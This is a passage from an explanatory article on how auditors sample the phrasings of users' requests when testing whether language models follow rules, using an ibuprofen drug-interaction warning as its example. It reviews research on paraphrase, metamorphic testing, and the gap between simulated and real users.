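# Coverage and unbiased sampling of the ways people phrase requests to AI systems

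## What is the space of phrasings, and why do auditors sample it?

In AI auditing, the phrasing space of a request is the set of all wordings a person could use to make it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and many voice assistants, can reply differently when the wording changes, even if the user wants the same thing. An auditor who checks whether a model follows a stated rule can't test every wording, so they test a sample, and the choice of sample affects the result.

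Take the rule "warn of a known drug interaction". Ibuprofen, a painkiller that pharmacies sell without a prescription, can raise blood pressure and weaken several of the drugs that doctors prescribe to lower it. With some of those drugs it can also harm the kidneys. A user on blood-pressure pills who asks about ibuprofen should get a warning, and users might ask in any of these ways:

- Full sentence: "Is it safe to take ibuprofen while I am on medication for high blood pressure?"
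- Fragment with typos: "ibuprofin w bp pils ok"
- Dialect (here African American English): "I be taking pills for my pressure every morning. It's okay if I take some ibuprofen too?"
- Anxious message with backstory: "My back has been agony since I moved a sofa on Saturday and I've barely slept. My mum had a stroke at 60 so I'm scared of getting this wrong. I'm on tablets for my blood pressure. Can I have an ibuprofen or not?"
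- Voice-assistant style: "hey can i take ibuprofen with my blood pressure medicine"

A request is what the user wants. Here, all five users want to know whether they can combine ibuprofen with their pills. Each of their messages is a phrasing, meaning one exact wording, including its spelling, punctuation and length. Two phrasings are paraphrases if somebody judges that they make the same request. The generator is whatever produces the phrasings for a test. It may be a group of people, a program that swaps words by fixed rules or, increasingly, another language model, whose wording tends to differ from what people type.

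The violation rate is the share of phrasings in some population on which the model breaks the rule. Most models vary their replies from one run to the next, so it helps to write v(x) for the probability that phrasing x gets a reply without the warning, and w(x) for the weight of that phrasing, for instance the share of users who word the request that way. The violation rate is then

V = Σ w(x) · v(x), summed over every phrasing x in the population.

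If the model always gave the same reply to the same message, v(x) would be 0 or 1 and V would be the weighted share of phrasings that fail.

Nobody can compute this sum directly, because there are too many phrasings to list. Suppose a user has five ways to open the question, four verbs for taking a pill, ten names for ibuprofen (including brands and misspellings), ten names for the blood-pressure pills and five ways to join the two. That makes 10,000 phrasings of one short question. Variations in typos, word order and punctuation multiply that number, and users can also add a backstory of any length about anything.

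### Where the same request ends

The space of phrasings also has no clear boundary. Few sentences are paraphrases in the strict logical sense of meaning exactly the same thing, so Bhagat and Hovy (2013), in *What Is a Paraphrase?*, accept approximate equivalence. They treat saying that a bus "seats" 40 pupils and saying that it must "cram in" 40 as paraphrases, although the second is plainly a complaint. They listed 25 operations that turn a sentence into such a "quasi-paraphrase" and asked two annotators to judge ten examples of each. The annotators accepted 95% of the synonym swaps, 85% of the switches between active and passive voice and 70% of the tense changes. Their agreement with each other was 0.66 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

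Some of these operations matter little in a news report but a lot in a question about medication. A change of tense turns "can I take ibuprofen" into "I took ibuprofen", and the user then needs to know what symptoms to watch for. Another operation replaces a general word with a more specific one. "Blood-pressure pills" might become the name of a single drug, and ibuprofen interacts with some of those drugs more than with others. Both rewrites could count as paraphrases by Bhagat and Hovy's standard, even though they change the right answer somewhat.

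The mix of operations also depends on where the paraphrases come from. In the sentence pairs that Bhagat and Hovy took from a corpus of multiple translations, synonym swaps and changes to function words made up 74% of the differences. In pairs from a Microsoft Research corpus, these made up 49%, and another 32% relied on knowledge of the world, as when "the government" replaces a president's name. They concluded that the usefulness of a paraphrase probably depends on the application.

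Vila Rigat (2013) took that further in her thesis. She wrote its first article, *Is This a Paraphrase? What Kind?* (published in 2014), with Martí and Rodríguez. They describe paraphrase as a continuum from identical meaning to no similarity at all, with no fixed point where paraphrase ends, so researchers draw the line where their task needs it. One of their borderline cases pairs "close the door" with a remark about the draught, which can express the same intention with quite different meanings. Their classification excludes such pairs because it is based on semantic content, but an auditor would probably want to include them. For example, "I'm on blood pressure tablets and all we've got in the house is ibuprofen" contains no question, but any pharmacist would understand that the speaker is asking whether it's safe to take ibuprofen. The phrasing space of a request is therefore wider than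 the linguists' set of paraphrases in some directions and narrower in others.

Tone and added detail cause most of the trouble. The anxious message above still calls for the warning, so under the rule it makes the same request as the full sentence. The two replies should probably differ in other respects, though, because a frightened person may need some reassurance first, and a mother's stroke is a piece of medical history. If the backstory also mentioned weak kidneys, the warning ought to be firmer. If it mentioned that the user's cardiologist had already approved the combination, a reply could reasonably leave out the standard warning. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) presents a test that places a problem in different framing contexts that should make no difference to an agent's reasoning. That works when the context is irrelevant to the answer, but in medical advice the context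 often contains facts that change the answer.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) gives arguments for and against expecting a model to treat reworded instructions identically. It studies the instructions people use to have one language model grade another's output, so its evidence applies to users' requests only by analogy. The argument for identical treatment comes from formal semantics, in which a sentence's meaning depends on its parts and how they combine, and a rational agent should act on that meaning however it is worded. The argument against comes from pragmatics, the study of what listeners infer from how something is put. A grader told to check that a text is "clear and easy to comprehend", rather than merely "understandable", may infer that comprehension is not to be taken for granted and apply a stricter standard. Three annotators rated how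 far pairs of the reworded instructions set the same task, and the average was 76 out of 100, which is high but leaves some room for the pragmatic argument.

Auditors can list beforehand what a rewording must not change. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, did this for the written policies that a judging model applies to another system's conduct. Three annotators checked each rewritten policy on six points, such as the strength of the obligation, its scope and its exceptions. The verdict should stay the same if a rewrite preserved all six, but a change to even one could justify a different verdict. For the ibuprofen request, a similar checklist could hold fixed which drugs the user names, whether the user has already taken a dose, who the patient is and which illnesses the message mentions, while letting spelling, dialect, length and tone vary freely.

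Annotators still need judgement when they have a checklist. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave annotators explicit criteria for judging paraphrases written by language models. Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.75 or higher for rewrites into formal style. It was only 0.16 to 0.23 for synonym swaps, mostly because the annotators differed over whether a sentence sounded natural. For rewrites into African American English, kappa was 0.45 for one model's paraphrases and 0.59 for the other's, and none of the annotators had formal expertise in that dialect. An auditor who wants to include the third ibuprofen message in the sample needs somebody who can tell whether a speaker would write it.

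### What a difference between phrasings shows

If two phrasings make the same request, the rule applies to both or to neither. So if the model warns the user who wrote the full sentence but not the user who wrote the fragment, it has made a mistake with one of them. The auditor can establish this even if it is unclear whether the rule covers a single tablet.

Software engineers call this metamorphic testing and use it when they have no answer key. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write the logic as an implication between two relations, R_i ⇒ R_o. R_i is a relation between inputs, such as "x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁". R_o is the relation that should then hold between the outputs, such as "f(x₁) = f(x₂)", where f is the system under test. A test fails when R_i holds and R_o does not. In a rule audit, f(x) need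 only record whether the reply contains the warning, since two good replies will rarely match word for word. R_o can also require the outputs to differ. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) notes that some controlled changes to the input should leave the output as it was, while others should alter it predictably. Adding weak kidneys to the ibuprofen message is a change of the second kind.

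The comparison cannot detect the fault in a model that never warns anybody, because that model is perfectly consistent. An auditor therefore still has to check replies against the rule wherever the rule is clear. Cho and colleagues found that labelled answers exposed more faults than comparison did, though comparison exposed some that labelled answers did not.

The method also produces false alarms. Across three models and about 560,000 tests, Cho and colleagues recorded an average failure rate of 18%, but when they checked 937 of the reported failures by hand, only about 60% were genuine. They attributed most of the false alarms to the method's limits with natural-language inputs. A supposed paraphrase can cause a false alarm if its meaning has drifted from the original, so it matters in practice which phrasings count as the same request.

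Chance is another source of error. Suppose the model omits the warning in 30% of its replies to both the full sentence and the fragment, so that wording has no effect. An auditor who collects one reply to each will still see a difference 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). To estimate the effect of wording, Weng and colleagues run the identical prompt several times, measure how often the verdict changes, and subtract that rate from the rate at which it changes under rewording.

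Requiring perfect consistency across rewordings of a grading task would hold models to a stricter standard than human graders meet. When Subasic and colleagues gave ten human annotators the reworded grading instructions, agreement was 0.80 on one version of kappa. Models scored 0.89 when the wording was fixed and 0.40 on average when it varied (elsewhere the paper gives the second figure as 0.24). A drug warning is simpler than a grading task, so an auditor could fairly expect more consistency there.

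### Average, worst-served group, any violation

How to draw the sample depends on what the auditor wants to find out. Suppose 5% of users write the ibuprofen request in a dialect, and the model omits the warning from 20% of its replies to them and 1% of its replies to everyone else. The auditor can test 400 phrasings, with one reply to each.

To estimate the average violation rate, auditors should sample each kind of phrasing about as often as users produce it. The true rate here is 1.95%, and 400 random phrasings would estimate it with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. A hospital would want to know this rate before giving its patients access to the model, because it predicts how many of them will miss the warning. Auditors first have to decide whose phrasings count and how much, because the hospital's patients may not write like the users of a general chatbot.

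The same 400 phrasings are poorly suited to finding the worst-served group. Only about 20 of them would be in the dialect, so the estimate for those users would have a standard error of roughly nine points, too large to distinguish a serious failure from a mild one. Drawing 200 phrasings from each group reduces it to about three. The auditor has to define the groups first, by dialect, spelling, length or some other feature of the language. If there are many small groups, the one that looks worst probably does so partly by chance. Averages can also hide opposing effects. Chataigner and colleagues found that rewording a set of questions about social bias changed the accuracy of one model, Llama-3-8B, by only 0.12% overall, because a 1.92% gain from formal rewrites and a 1.6% loss from synonym swaps largely cancelled. Kinds of rewording only approximate kinds of user, but opposite effects on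 different groups of users would cancel in the same way.

An auditor who wants to know whether the model ever breaks the rule has little use for a representative sample. If one message in 10,000 triggers a failure, 400 random draws have about a 4% chance of including such a message. It makes more sense to search for failures deliberately, by trying odd spellings, long distracting backstories and half-finished sentences, and following up on whatever nearly worked. One confirmed failure shows that the model can break the rule, which may be all that matters where a single violation could kill somebody. But this kind of search doesn't show how common failures are. If an auditor picks 100 phrasings for being difficult and 30 fail, the violation rate among real users could be 30% or a small fraction of 1%.

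## How does wording written by language models differ from what people type?

An auditor who needs 400 phrasings of the ibuprofen question can have a language model write them in minutes. Collecting them from patients is slow and raises privacy problems, so a model now usually writes them. Its phrasings give a fair estimate of the violation rate only if it words requests much as users do, or if the differences don't affect the replies. Researchers have compared models with people on grammar, on behaviour over a whole conversation and on what they mention in search queries. They found gaps in all three, but the apparent size of a gap depends heavily on what they measured.

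### Grammar and register

The grammar comparisons are based on a method from the linguist Douglas Biber's *Variation across Speech and Writing* (1988). Biber counted 67 features of grammar and vocabulary in texts from 23 registers. A register is a variety of language tied to a situation of use, such as a text message or a formal letter. The features include past-tense verbs, adjectives placed before a noun, and nominalisations (nouns built from verbs or adjectives, such as "medication"). The counts of many features rise and fall together. For instance, stories contain many past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, while legal contracts contain few of either. Biber used factor analysis, a statistical technique that finds groups of measurements that vary together, to condense the 67 counts into six dimensions. A text's score on a dimension is a weighted sum of its counts.

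| Dimension | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved (personal, interactive) | Informational |
| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative |
| 3 | Reference that depends on the situation ("the ones I got yesterday") | Explicit reference ("the tablets which my doctor prescribed") |
| 4 | Openly persuasive | Neutral |
| 5 | Abstract | Non-abstract |
| 6 | Elaborated on the spot, as in unplanned speech | Integrated, as in edited prose |

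The anxious ibuprofen message would fall towards the involved end of dimension 1 because it has contractions and uses "I" many times, while the full sentence about "medication for high blood pressure" leans more towards the informational end.

*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) uses Biber's counts to compare text from people with text from seven open-source models. All seven were instruction-tuned, or trained further to follow instructions, as chatbots are. The human texts were everyday conversations, news reports, wikiHow instructions, short stories from an online forum and introductions to research papers, all from before the release of ChatGPT. For each human text, the model received a description of the situation, such as who was talking and about what, and wrote its own version without seeing the original. An auditor does something similar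 when asking a model to write a message from a worried patient.

Each text then becomes a point with 67 coordinates. To measure how far the human points lie from the model's points, the study uses the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) − 2 · mean k(x, y) + mean k(y, y′)

Here x and x′ are human texts, y and y′ are model texts, and k is a similarity score that is high when two texts have similar counts. If models wrote like people, a human text would resemble a model text as much as it resembles another human text, and the three terms would cancel. They don't cancel exactly in a finite sample, so two samples of 600 human texts from the same register still differed by up to about 0.0025. Every model differed from the human texts by more than that in every register.

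The gap was much wider for conversation than for wikiHow articles, which is a problem for anyone who wants informal requests. In conversation, all seven models wrote in a less involved style than people. They also used more "pied piping", the construction in "the condition for which I take tablets". Across all five registers they used longer words, and almost everywhere they used more nominalisations and present-participle clauses. A model that writes this way might well produce the full-sentence version of the ibuprofen question many times and rarely produce "ibuprofin w bp pils ok".

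Showing the models one to three human examples helped a little in some cases, but no model came within the human range. Changing the tone, order and formality of the prompt shifted the distances without changing the ranking of the models, though Nieth and colleagues tested this only for conversation. Size didn't reliably predict which model came closest to people, so an auditor can't count on the largest model for natural phrasings. The two Qwen models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, came closest in conversation, stories and news, while the larger Apertus 70B came closest in research papers and wikiHow articles.

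The study also compared how much texts varied, by adding up the variances of the 67 features. In four registers the models tended to vary less than people, although two models matched the human range for research papers. In conversation the models varied more than people, but they also differed greatly from people in that register, so the extra variation can't have been the kind that people produce.

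None of the five registers consists of messages to a chatbot, so these results apply to audit phrasings only by analogy. Biber's counts become stable at around 400 tokens (roughly 300 words), but a typical ibuprofen question has about ten words, so an auditor would have to pool many messages before counting. The 67 features also leave out spelling, so the method would miss one of the most obvious differences between a model's phrasing and a hurried user's.

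Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave models an easier task. They showed 16 models the first 500 words of a human text, asked for a continuation in the same style, and compared the result with what the author had actually written next. Authors drift too, so the score for each dimension d takes that drift into account:

b_d = mean (author's continuation − model's continuation) / standard error of (author's continuation − author's opening)

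Even with a 500-word sample of the style to copy, most models made English texts more informational (dimension 1) and more explicit about what they referred to (dimension 3). They reproduced narrative style and on-the-spot elaboration (dimension 6) fairly well. The shift towards explicit reference was the most consistent, and it matters for an audit because users often leave things out. Someone who types "can I take one with these" expects the reader to work out what "these" are, and a model that spells everything out makes the request easier to understand.

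Some models came very close to the human authors. The closest was the base version of Llama 3.1, which had been trained only to continue text and not yet to follow instructions. Its average shift was comparable to the drift within human texts. The instruction-tuned version failed completely on some texts and gave them all nearly the same scores on two dimensions.

Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, had no systematic effect on style, so auditors who raise it will probably get different words in much the same register. Results were also far worse in Czech than in English. The best model in Czech, Claude 3 Opus, had an overall shift close to 40, which even the worst models barely exceeded in English. The newest models tested were GPT-4.5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced them and may do better in Czech.

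### Behaviour over a conversation

Requests to a chatbot often develop over several messages. A user simulator is a language model that plays the user, so it has to state the request, react to the replies and supply whatever it left out. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, tested 24 simulators against 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, a log of conversations between people and a public chatbot. For each conversation, the simulator received a summary of what the real user had wanted and tried to get it from an assistant. The prompt told the simulator that users make typos, neglect punctuation and are lazy about typing, but that it shouldn't overdo this. Any remaining gap between simulated and real users therefore persisted despite this instruction.

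The comparison has four steps:

1. **Describe.** A language model describes how the user behaved in each conversation, under six headings: requests, responses, background information, communication style and two schemes for labelling what a message does, such as asking, thanking or rejecting. It leaves out the topic.
2. **Embed.** A second model converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers.
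3. **Cluster.** An algorithm sorts the real and simulated conversations together into 500 clusters of similar behaviour.
4. **Compare.** For each cluster c, the researchers calculate P(c), the share of real conversations that fall in it, and Q(c), the share of simulated ones.

If real users often behave in a way that the simulator rarely does, P(c) is much larger than Q(c). The forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence picks this up:

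KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) · log [P(c) / Q(c)]

Suppose curt orders make up 10% of real conversations (P) and 1% of simulated ones (Q). That cluster adds 0.10 × ln 10, or about 0.23, to the forward divergence, KL(P‖Q). The backward divergence, KL(Q‖P), grows when the simulator overproduces behaviour that is rare among users. The Jensen–Shannon divergence reflects both kinds of mismatch by comparing P and Q with their average. With natural logarithms, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69 for distributions with no cluster in common.

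These are the Jensen–Shannon figures for some of the simulators that Mehri and colleagues tested. The first row compares real users with other real users who had similar goals.

| User | Coding, all behaviour | Writing, all behaviour | Coding, style only | Writing, style only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.023 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 | 0.550 | 0.605 |
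| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 | 0.417 | 0.517 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 | 0.682 | 0.673 |
| humanlm-opinion (trained simulator) | 0.247 | 0.531 | 0.527 | 0.611 |
| UserLM-8b (trained simulator) | 0.349 | 0.411 | 0.356 | 0.424 |

On coding, the best simulators were about nine times as far from real users as real users were from each other, and all of them did worse on writing. Communication style was among the weakest areas. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding, the divergence from real users was 0.126 for requests and 0.202 for background information, but 0.550 for style. One labelling scheme gave a higher figure, 0.676, but it is a much noisier measure because two groups of real users already differed by 0.321 under it.

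The clusters also indicate what the differences are. When simulating coders, Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely produced the terse messages, businesslike exchanges and flat commands that real users wrote, and it produced too many greetings, thanks and goodbyes. The shortage of terse messages would affect an auditor who tests one message at a time, but the extra thanks and goodbyes mostly would not, because they usually come later in a conversation.

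Forward and backward KL were close for most simulators (0.261 and 0.265 for GPT-5.4 on coding), which suggests that simulators miss about as much behaviour as they invent. However, the researchers smoothed the distributions before calculating KL, which probably lowered the values considerably. Without smoothing, the Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed a quarter of the sum of the two KL values. That limit would be 0.13 for GPT-5.4, but the divergence in the table is 0.248.

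The gap appears to be real. People could make sense of the clusters: when fifteen annotators saw sets of three descriptions, two of them from the same cluster, they picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The ranking of simulators stayed largely the same with other embedding models or a different number of clusters. A simple classifier could also tell real from simulated users by their descriptions with at least 91% accuracy for every simulator.

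However, when Mehri and colleagues skipped the first step and embedded the users' actual messages instead of descriptions of their behaviour, the divergence for GPT-5.4 fell from 0.248 to 0.070 on coding and from 0.479 to 0.249 on writing. They attribute the drop to simulated and real users pursuing the same goals and so using many of the same words. That is plausible, because messages about the same task, such as sorting a list in Python, tend to have similar embeddings. The "nine times as far" figure therefore describes differences in behaviour as a language model summarises it, not differences in spelling or vocabulary.

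The simulators also talked to a different assistant, a Qwen model, while WildChat users talked to ChatGPT or GPT-4. People adapt to the replies they get, so the assistant may account for part of the gap. The comparison between real users doesn't correct for this, because both groups of users had talked to OpenAI's models. WildChat's users also probably include an unusual number of developers, so other groups of people could be more or less similar to the simulators.

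### Training simulators and combining them

Researchers had trained two of the 24 simulators specifically to play users. Both have only 8 billion parameters, yet they were competitive with the best commercial models. UserLM-8b had the lowest divergence of all the simulators on writing. It also came closest to real users in communication style, scoring 0.356 on coding against 0.417 for GPT-5.4, the best general-purpose model. Under the noisier labelling scheme, its lead on coding was larger, at 0.505 against 0.621 for gpt-oss-120b. Training on what people typed seems to give a model some of the bluntness that prompting does not produce.

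However, UserLM-8b was trained on WildChat, which was also the source of the test conversations, and Mehri and colleagues warn that this overlap may inflate its score. The other trained simulator, humanlm-opinion, matched the best commercial models on coding but trailed them on writing. A good score on one public log may not carry over to other users, so a hospital that wanted to simulate how its patients phrase requests would need to check a trained simulator against messages from those patients.

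Mixing simulators helped only a little, and sometimes made results worse. When the researchers picked Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 at random for each conversation, divergence fell from 0.246 for the better of the two to 0.226 on coding, but only from 0.466 to 0.459 on writing. Pairing GPT-5.4 with UserLM-8b lowered divergence on writing to 0.401, slightly better than UserLM-8b alone, but made coding slightly worse than GPT-5.4 alone. Adding a similar but weaker simulator increased divergence. On coding, gemma-4-31B-it scored 0.297 by itself and 0.346 when mixed with Claude Haiku 4.5.

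Simulators tend to resemble each other. In 30% of comparisons between two simulators, the divergence was below 0.10, and models from the same family were usually the most alike. An auditor who collects phrasings from five commercial models may therefore get much the same polite wording from all five. Adding one unusual generator is likely to improve coverage more than adding several ordinary ones, provided that it differs from them in the ways that people do.

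### Words that users would not know yet

Search queries allow a cleaner comparison of content because researchers have collected many human queries for the same need. The UQV100 collection has 100 short "backstories", each describing why somebody wants to search. From these, 263 crowd workers wrote 10,835 queries without seeing any search results. In *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026) had eight language models write a total of 77,004 queries for the same backstories and checked where the ideas in those queries came from.

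One backstory concerns a friend who is worried about mad cow disease after a trip to Britain. A person might search for "mad cow disease symptoms in humans". A model produced a query about prion disease and "classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", terms the searcher would probably learn only from the results. The study calls these answer-side concepts, meaning that they are missing from the backstory and from every human query, prominent in the documents that answer the question, and too specific to count as general words.

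With an ordinary prompt, 6.84% of the models' specific concepts were on the answer side, and 33.5% of their queries contained at least one. The headline figure of 7.40% also includes prompts that deliberately showed the models text or terms from the relevant documents. Asking the models to write as experts raised the share of queries containing an answer-side concept from 33.5% to 41.5%, while telling them to stay within what the backstory supports lowered it to 20.7%.

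The human rate is zero by definition, so these percentages don't measure how much more often models do this than people. With more crowd workers, some of the flagged concepts would have appeared in human queries. Annotators checked 220 of them and judged that 45.5% would require research. Another 22.7% were things a person might know from experience, and most of the rest were common knowledge that nobody happened to type. The rate of concepts that a searcher couldn't have known may therefore be about half the reported one, which would still matter in an audit that assumes the user lacks this knowledge.

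The ibuprofen rule is such a case. A generator given the audit's topic, drug interactions, might write "Do NSAIDs make ACE inhibitors less effective?", which names both drug classes and hints at the answer. A model is probably more likely to warn this user than one who asks whether they can "have an ibuprofen". If too many test phrasings resemble the NSAID question, the audit is likely to underestimate the violation rate.

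How often this happens depends mostly on the subject. Topic explained about 67% of the variation in the rate between combinations of topic, prompt and model, while prompt and model each explained less than 1%. Filtering worked better than prompting. Ma and colleagues could find a query free of detected answer-side concepts for 99 of the 100 topics by choosing from several hundred candidates for each. They note that this selection changes the mix of queries, so the selected ones don't necessarily represent what people search for.

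Language models were poor judges of what people know, which makes them a poor choice for doing the filtering. They reclassified as common knowledge 16% to 32% of the concepts that human annotators had said would need research. The models agreed closely with each other (kappa up to 0.79) but only weakly with the annotators (0.21 to 0.37), so agreement among models doesn't show that a real user would know a term.

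Zendel and colleagues, cited by Ma and colleagues, found that queries written by models had more varied syntax than people's. One likely reason is that people often type a few keywords, which leaves little syntax to vary, while models write whole phrases. Zendel and colleagues nevertheless concluded that models aren't yet a suitable replacement for human searchers, because the two kinds of query led to different evaluation results.

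### Softened wording

A model that paraphrases a real message might tone it down. Given "shit i took ibuprofen on top of my bp pills am i gonna die", it could return "I accidentally took ibuprofen with my blood pressure medication. Should I be concerned?" The rewrite still says which drugs the user has taken, so it would pass a check of the medical facts, but it loses the panic. If the audited model handles panicking users badly, testing it with the rewritten message won't reveal the problem.

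The evidence above makes this plausible but doesn't establish it. The simulators in the WildChat comparison added warmth and dropped curt commands, but they wrote new messages from a summary, whereas a paraphraser works from the original wording. Milička and colleagues suggest that models may be unable to imitate some kinds of speaker, because illiterate people are missing from the training text and developers deliberately suppress others, such as political extremists. They draw this argument from earlier work and didn't test it in their own benchmark. An auditor can check for softening directly by paraphrasing real messages that contain swearing, fear or blunt descriptions of symptoms, and counting how many keep those features.

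### Why models write like this

Post-training, the stage in which developers turn a base model into a helpful assistant, is the best-supported explanation for these differences. When continuing English texts, base models matched the style better than most instruction-tuned models did. Nieth and colleagues provide weaker evidence. In four of the five registers, Apertus, which was trained on about 4 million instruction examples, wrote more like people than Llama 3.3 70B, which was trained on more than 10 million. But the two models differ in many other ways, including their original training data.

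Post-training can't be the whole explanation, because the base model davinci-002 also differed significantly from human style on three of Biber's dimensions. In user simulation, the only direct comparison is a preliminary one by Mehri and colleagues, who tested a single small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the writing task. Divergence from real users was 0.557 for the base version and 0.609 for the post-trained version. Divergence between real users was 0.020, so removing post-training reduced the gap between simulated and real users by only about 9%. Base models are bad at following instructions, including instructions to play a user, which may have hidden some of the benefit of removing post-training.

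The assistant's habitual politeness is a narrower version of the same explanation. Some experimental evidence suggests that the role itself affects style. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the long instructions that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT, instead of a short request to continue the text, its style became closer to that of GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o than to its own style with the short prompt. But the simulators in the WildChat comparison were told to act as lazy human typists, and at least one of them still thanked the assistant too much. None of these studies varied politeness while holding the rest of a model's training fixed, so the separate effect of politeness is unknown.

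Simulators may also differ from real users because they start with too clear a goal. Each one is given a neat summary, whereas a real user may begin with a vague idea and work it out along the way. The results for requests are some evidence against this explanation on coding tasks, where the best simulators came fairly close to real users in how they specified and broke down their goals, but they were much further off on writing tasks. Mehri and colleagues suggest the opposite explanation, that the summaries leave out the user's background and previous attempts, so a simulator may have too little information to sound like the person it replaces. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same simulator a vague goal, a precise goal and a goal with a personal history.

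## Does the missing wording change what a test finds?

Language models write longer, politer and more explicit messages than people do, but this skews an audit only if the model under test responds differently to the wording they leave out. Suppose the model under test omits the ibuprofen warning from 3% of its replies, whether the request is a full sentence or a fragment. An auditor who tests no fragments will still get the right violation rate. If the rate for fragments is instead 20%, the same auditor will miss most of the omissions.

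### Telling a wording effect from chance

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, correct for chance much as Weng and colleagues did, by measuring a noise ceiling, which is how often a model agrees with itself on exactly the same text. They studied 25 models acting as judges of other models' output, using 880 items. Each judge saw each item four times, twice under one wording of the grading instruction and twice under another. The effect of rewording is

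Δ = A_para − A_rep

where A_para is the share of items that get the same verdict under both wordings, and A_rep is the share that get the same verdict when the wording is identical. When Claude Haiku judged whether statements were true, it agreed with itself on 100% of the repeats and 95.6% of the rewordings, so rewording cost 4.4 percentage points.

On average, rewording lowered performance by 18.1 points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, 5.7 points for factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. Models from one developer tend to share weaknesses, so the researchers grouped them by developer when calculating the uncertainty. Only the drops for coherence and factual accuracy then clearly exceeded two points, the smallest effect they considered meaningful. The five-point scale caused much of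 the coherence effect, which shrank to 7.4 points when they reduced the ratings to "high" and "low". An audit that records only whether the reply contains a warning is closer to this two-category version. The researchers reworded grading instructions, so none of these figures applies directly to users' requests, but an auditor can use the same method.

A low noise ceiling, meaning that a judge often disagrees with itself, can hide a real effect of rewording. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Haiku through an agent harness, software that sent it items in batches, its self-agreement on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. The apparent loss of agreement from rewording also fell, from 20.6 points to 12.4, because there was less agreement to lose. They therefore don't interpret results with a ceiling below 90%.

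Agreement also makes differences in violation rates look small. If a model omits the warning from 10% of its replies to the full sentence and 30% of its replies to the fragment, two replies to the same wording will match 70% of the time on average, and two replies to different wordings will match 66% of the time. A 20-point difference in the violation rate therefore lowers agreement by only four points (for yes/no outcomes, the drop is the square of the difference). An auditor who wants to know how much wording matters, and in which direction, should compare the two violation rates directly. With 200 replies to each phrasing, the standard error of the difference between the rates would be about four points.

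### Simulated customers

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated users on τ-bench, a test of language models acting as customer-service agents that can look up and change customers' records. The researchers recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an item, and had 31 user simulators attempt the same tasks. Both the people and the simulators dealt with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

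The people used three words or fewer in 29.0% of their turns, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. They used polite expressions in 15.3% of their turns, compared with 49.0% for GPT-4o. In one task, the agent asked for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, an order number. The human customer typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", and that conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, mentioned that it didn't remember the order number and finished in three turns.

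The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and 77.8% with the most favourable of the 31 simulators. It also did better with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. Testing with only the most favourable simulator would underestimate how often the agent fails with people, giving a failure rate of 22% instead of 36%.

Wording is only one possible reason for this difference. Simulators volunteered more information, and people may have misread their instructions or given up early. GPT-4o's results also show that a simulator can have an unnatural style without changing the outcome much. Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty and averaged the differences in success rate between simulated and human customers. With GPT-4o as the customer, the average difference was 9.6 points, little more than the 8.1 points between separate groups of people. GPT-4o scored 31.5 out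 of 100 for similarity to human communication style, while the groups of people scored 87.4 when compared with each other.

The four simulators trained to imitate users or write in a more human way gave success rates below the human figure. The researchers attribute this to difficulty in following complicated role-play instructions, not to greater realism. One of them, UserLM-8b, had come closest to WildChat users in communication style, but in customer service it scored 30.8 for style and sometimes introduced itself as the agent.

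Asking for more realistic behaviour didn't solve the problem either. In a small experiment with 50 tasks, the researchers prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. Its share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human figure of 11%. But the average difference in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points, making the simulator less useful for predicting how the agent would perform with people.

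### Simulated searchers

Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026), in *AutoSim*, isolated the effect of the user's words more closely by giving real and simulated queries to the same search engine. The queries came from conversations in which each question builds on earlier ones. A language model playing the searcher wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 in the real messages. (The organisers of the test collection wrote the "real" messages, so they only approximate what the public would type.)

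The search engine used BM25, a standard method of matching keywords. The researchers scored its results with nDCG@5, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when relevant passages appear near the top of the first five results. The bias is the average score for simulated queries minus the average for real ones.

| Source of the queries | Average words | Bias on 2024 questions | Bias on 2023 questions |
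|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulator | 28 | +0.136 | +0.009 |
| Simulator told to be brief | 9 | +0.087 | −0.028 |
| Ordinary queries cut to a human length | 11 | +0.071 | −0.042 |
| Simulator trained on real messages | 12 | +0.014 | +0.015 |

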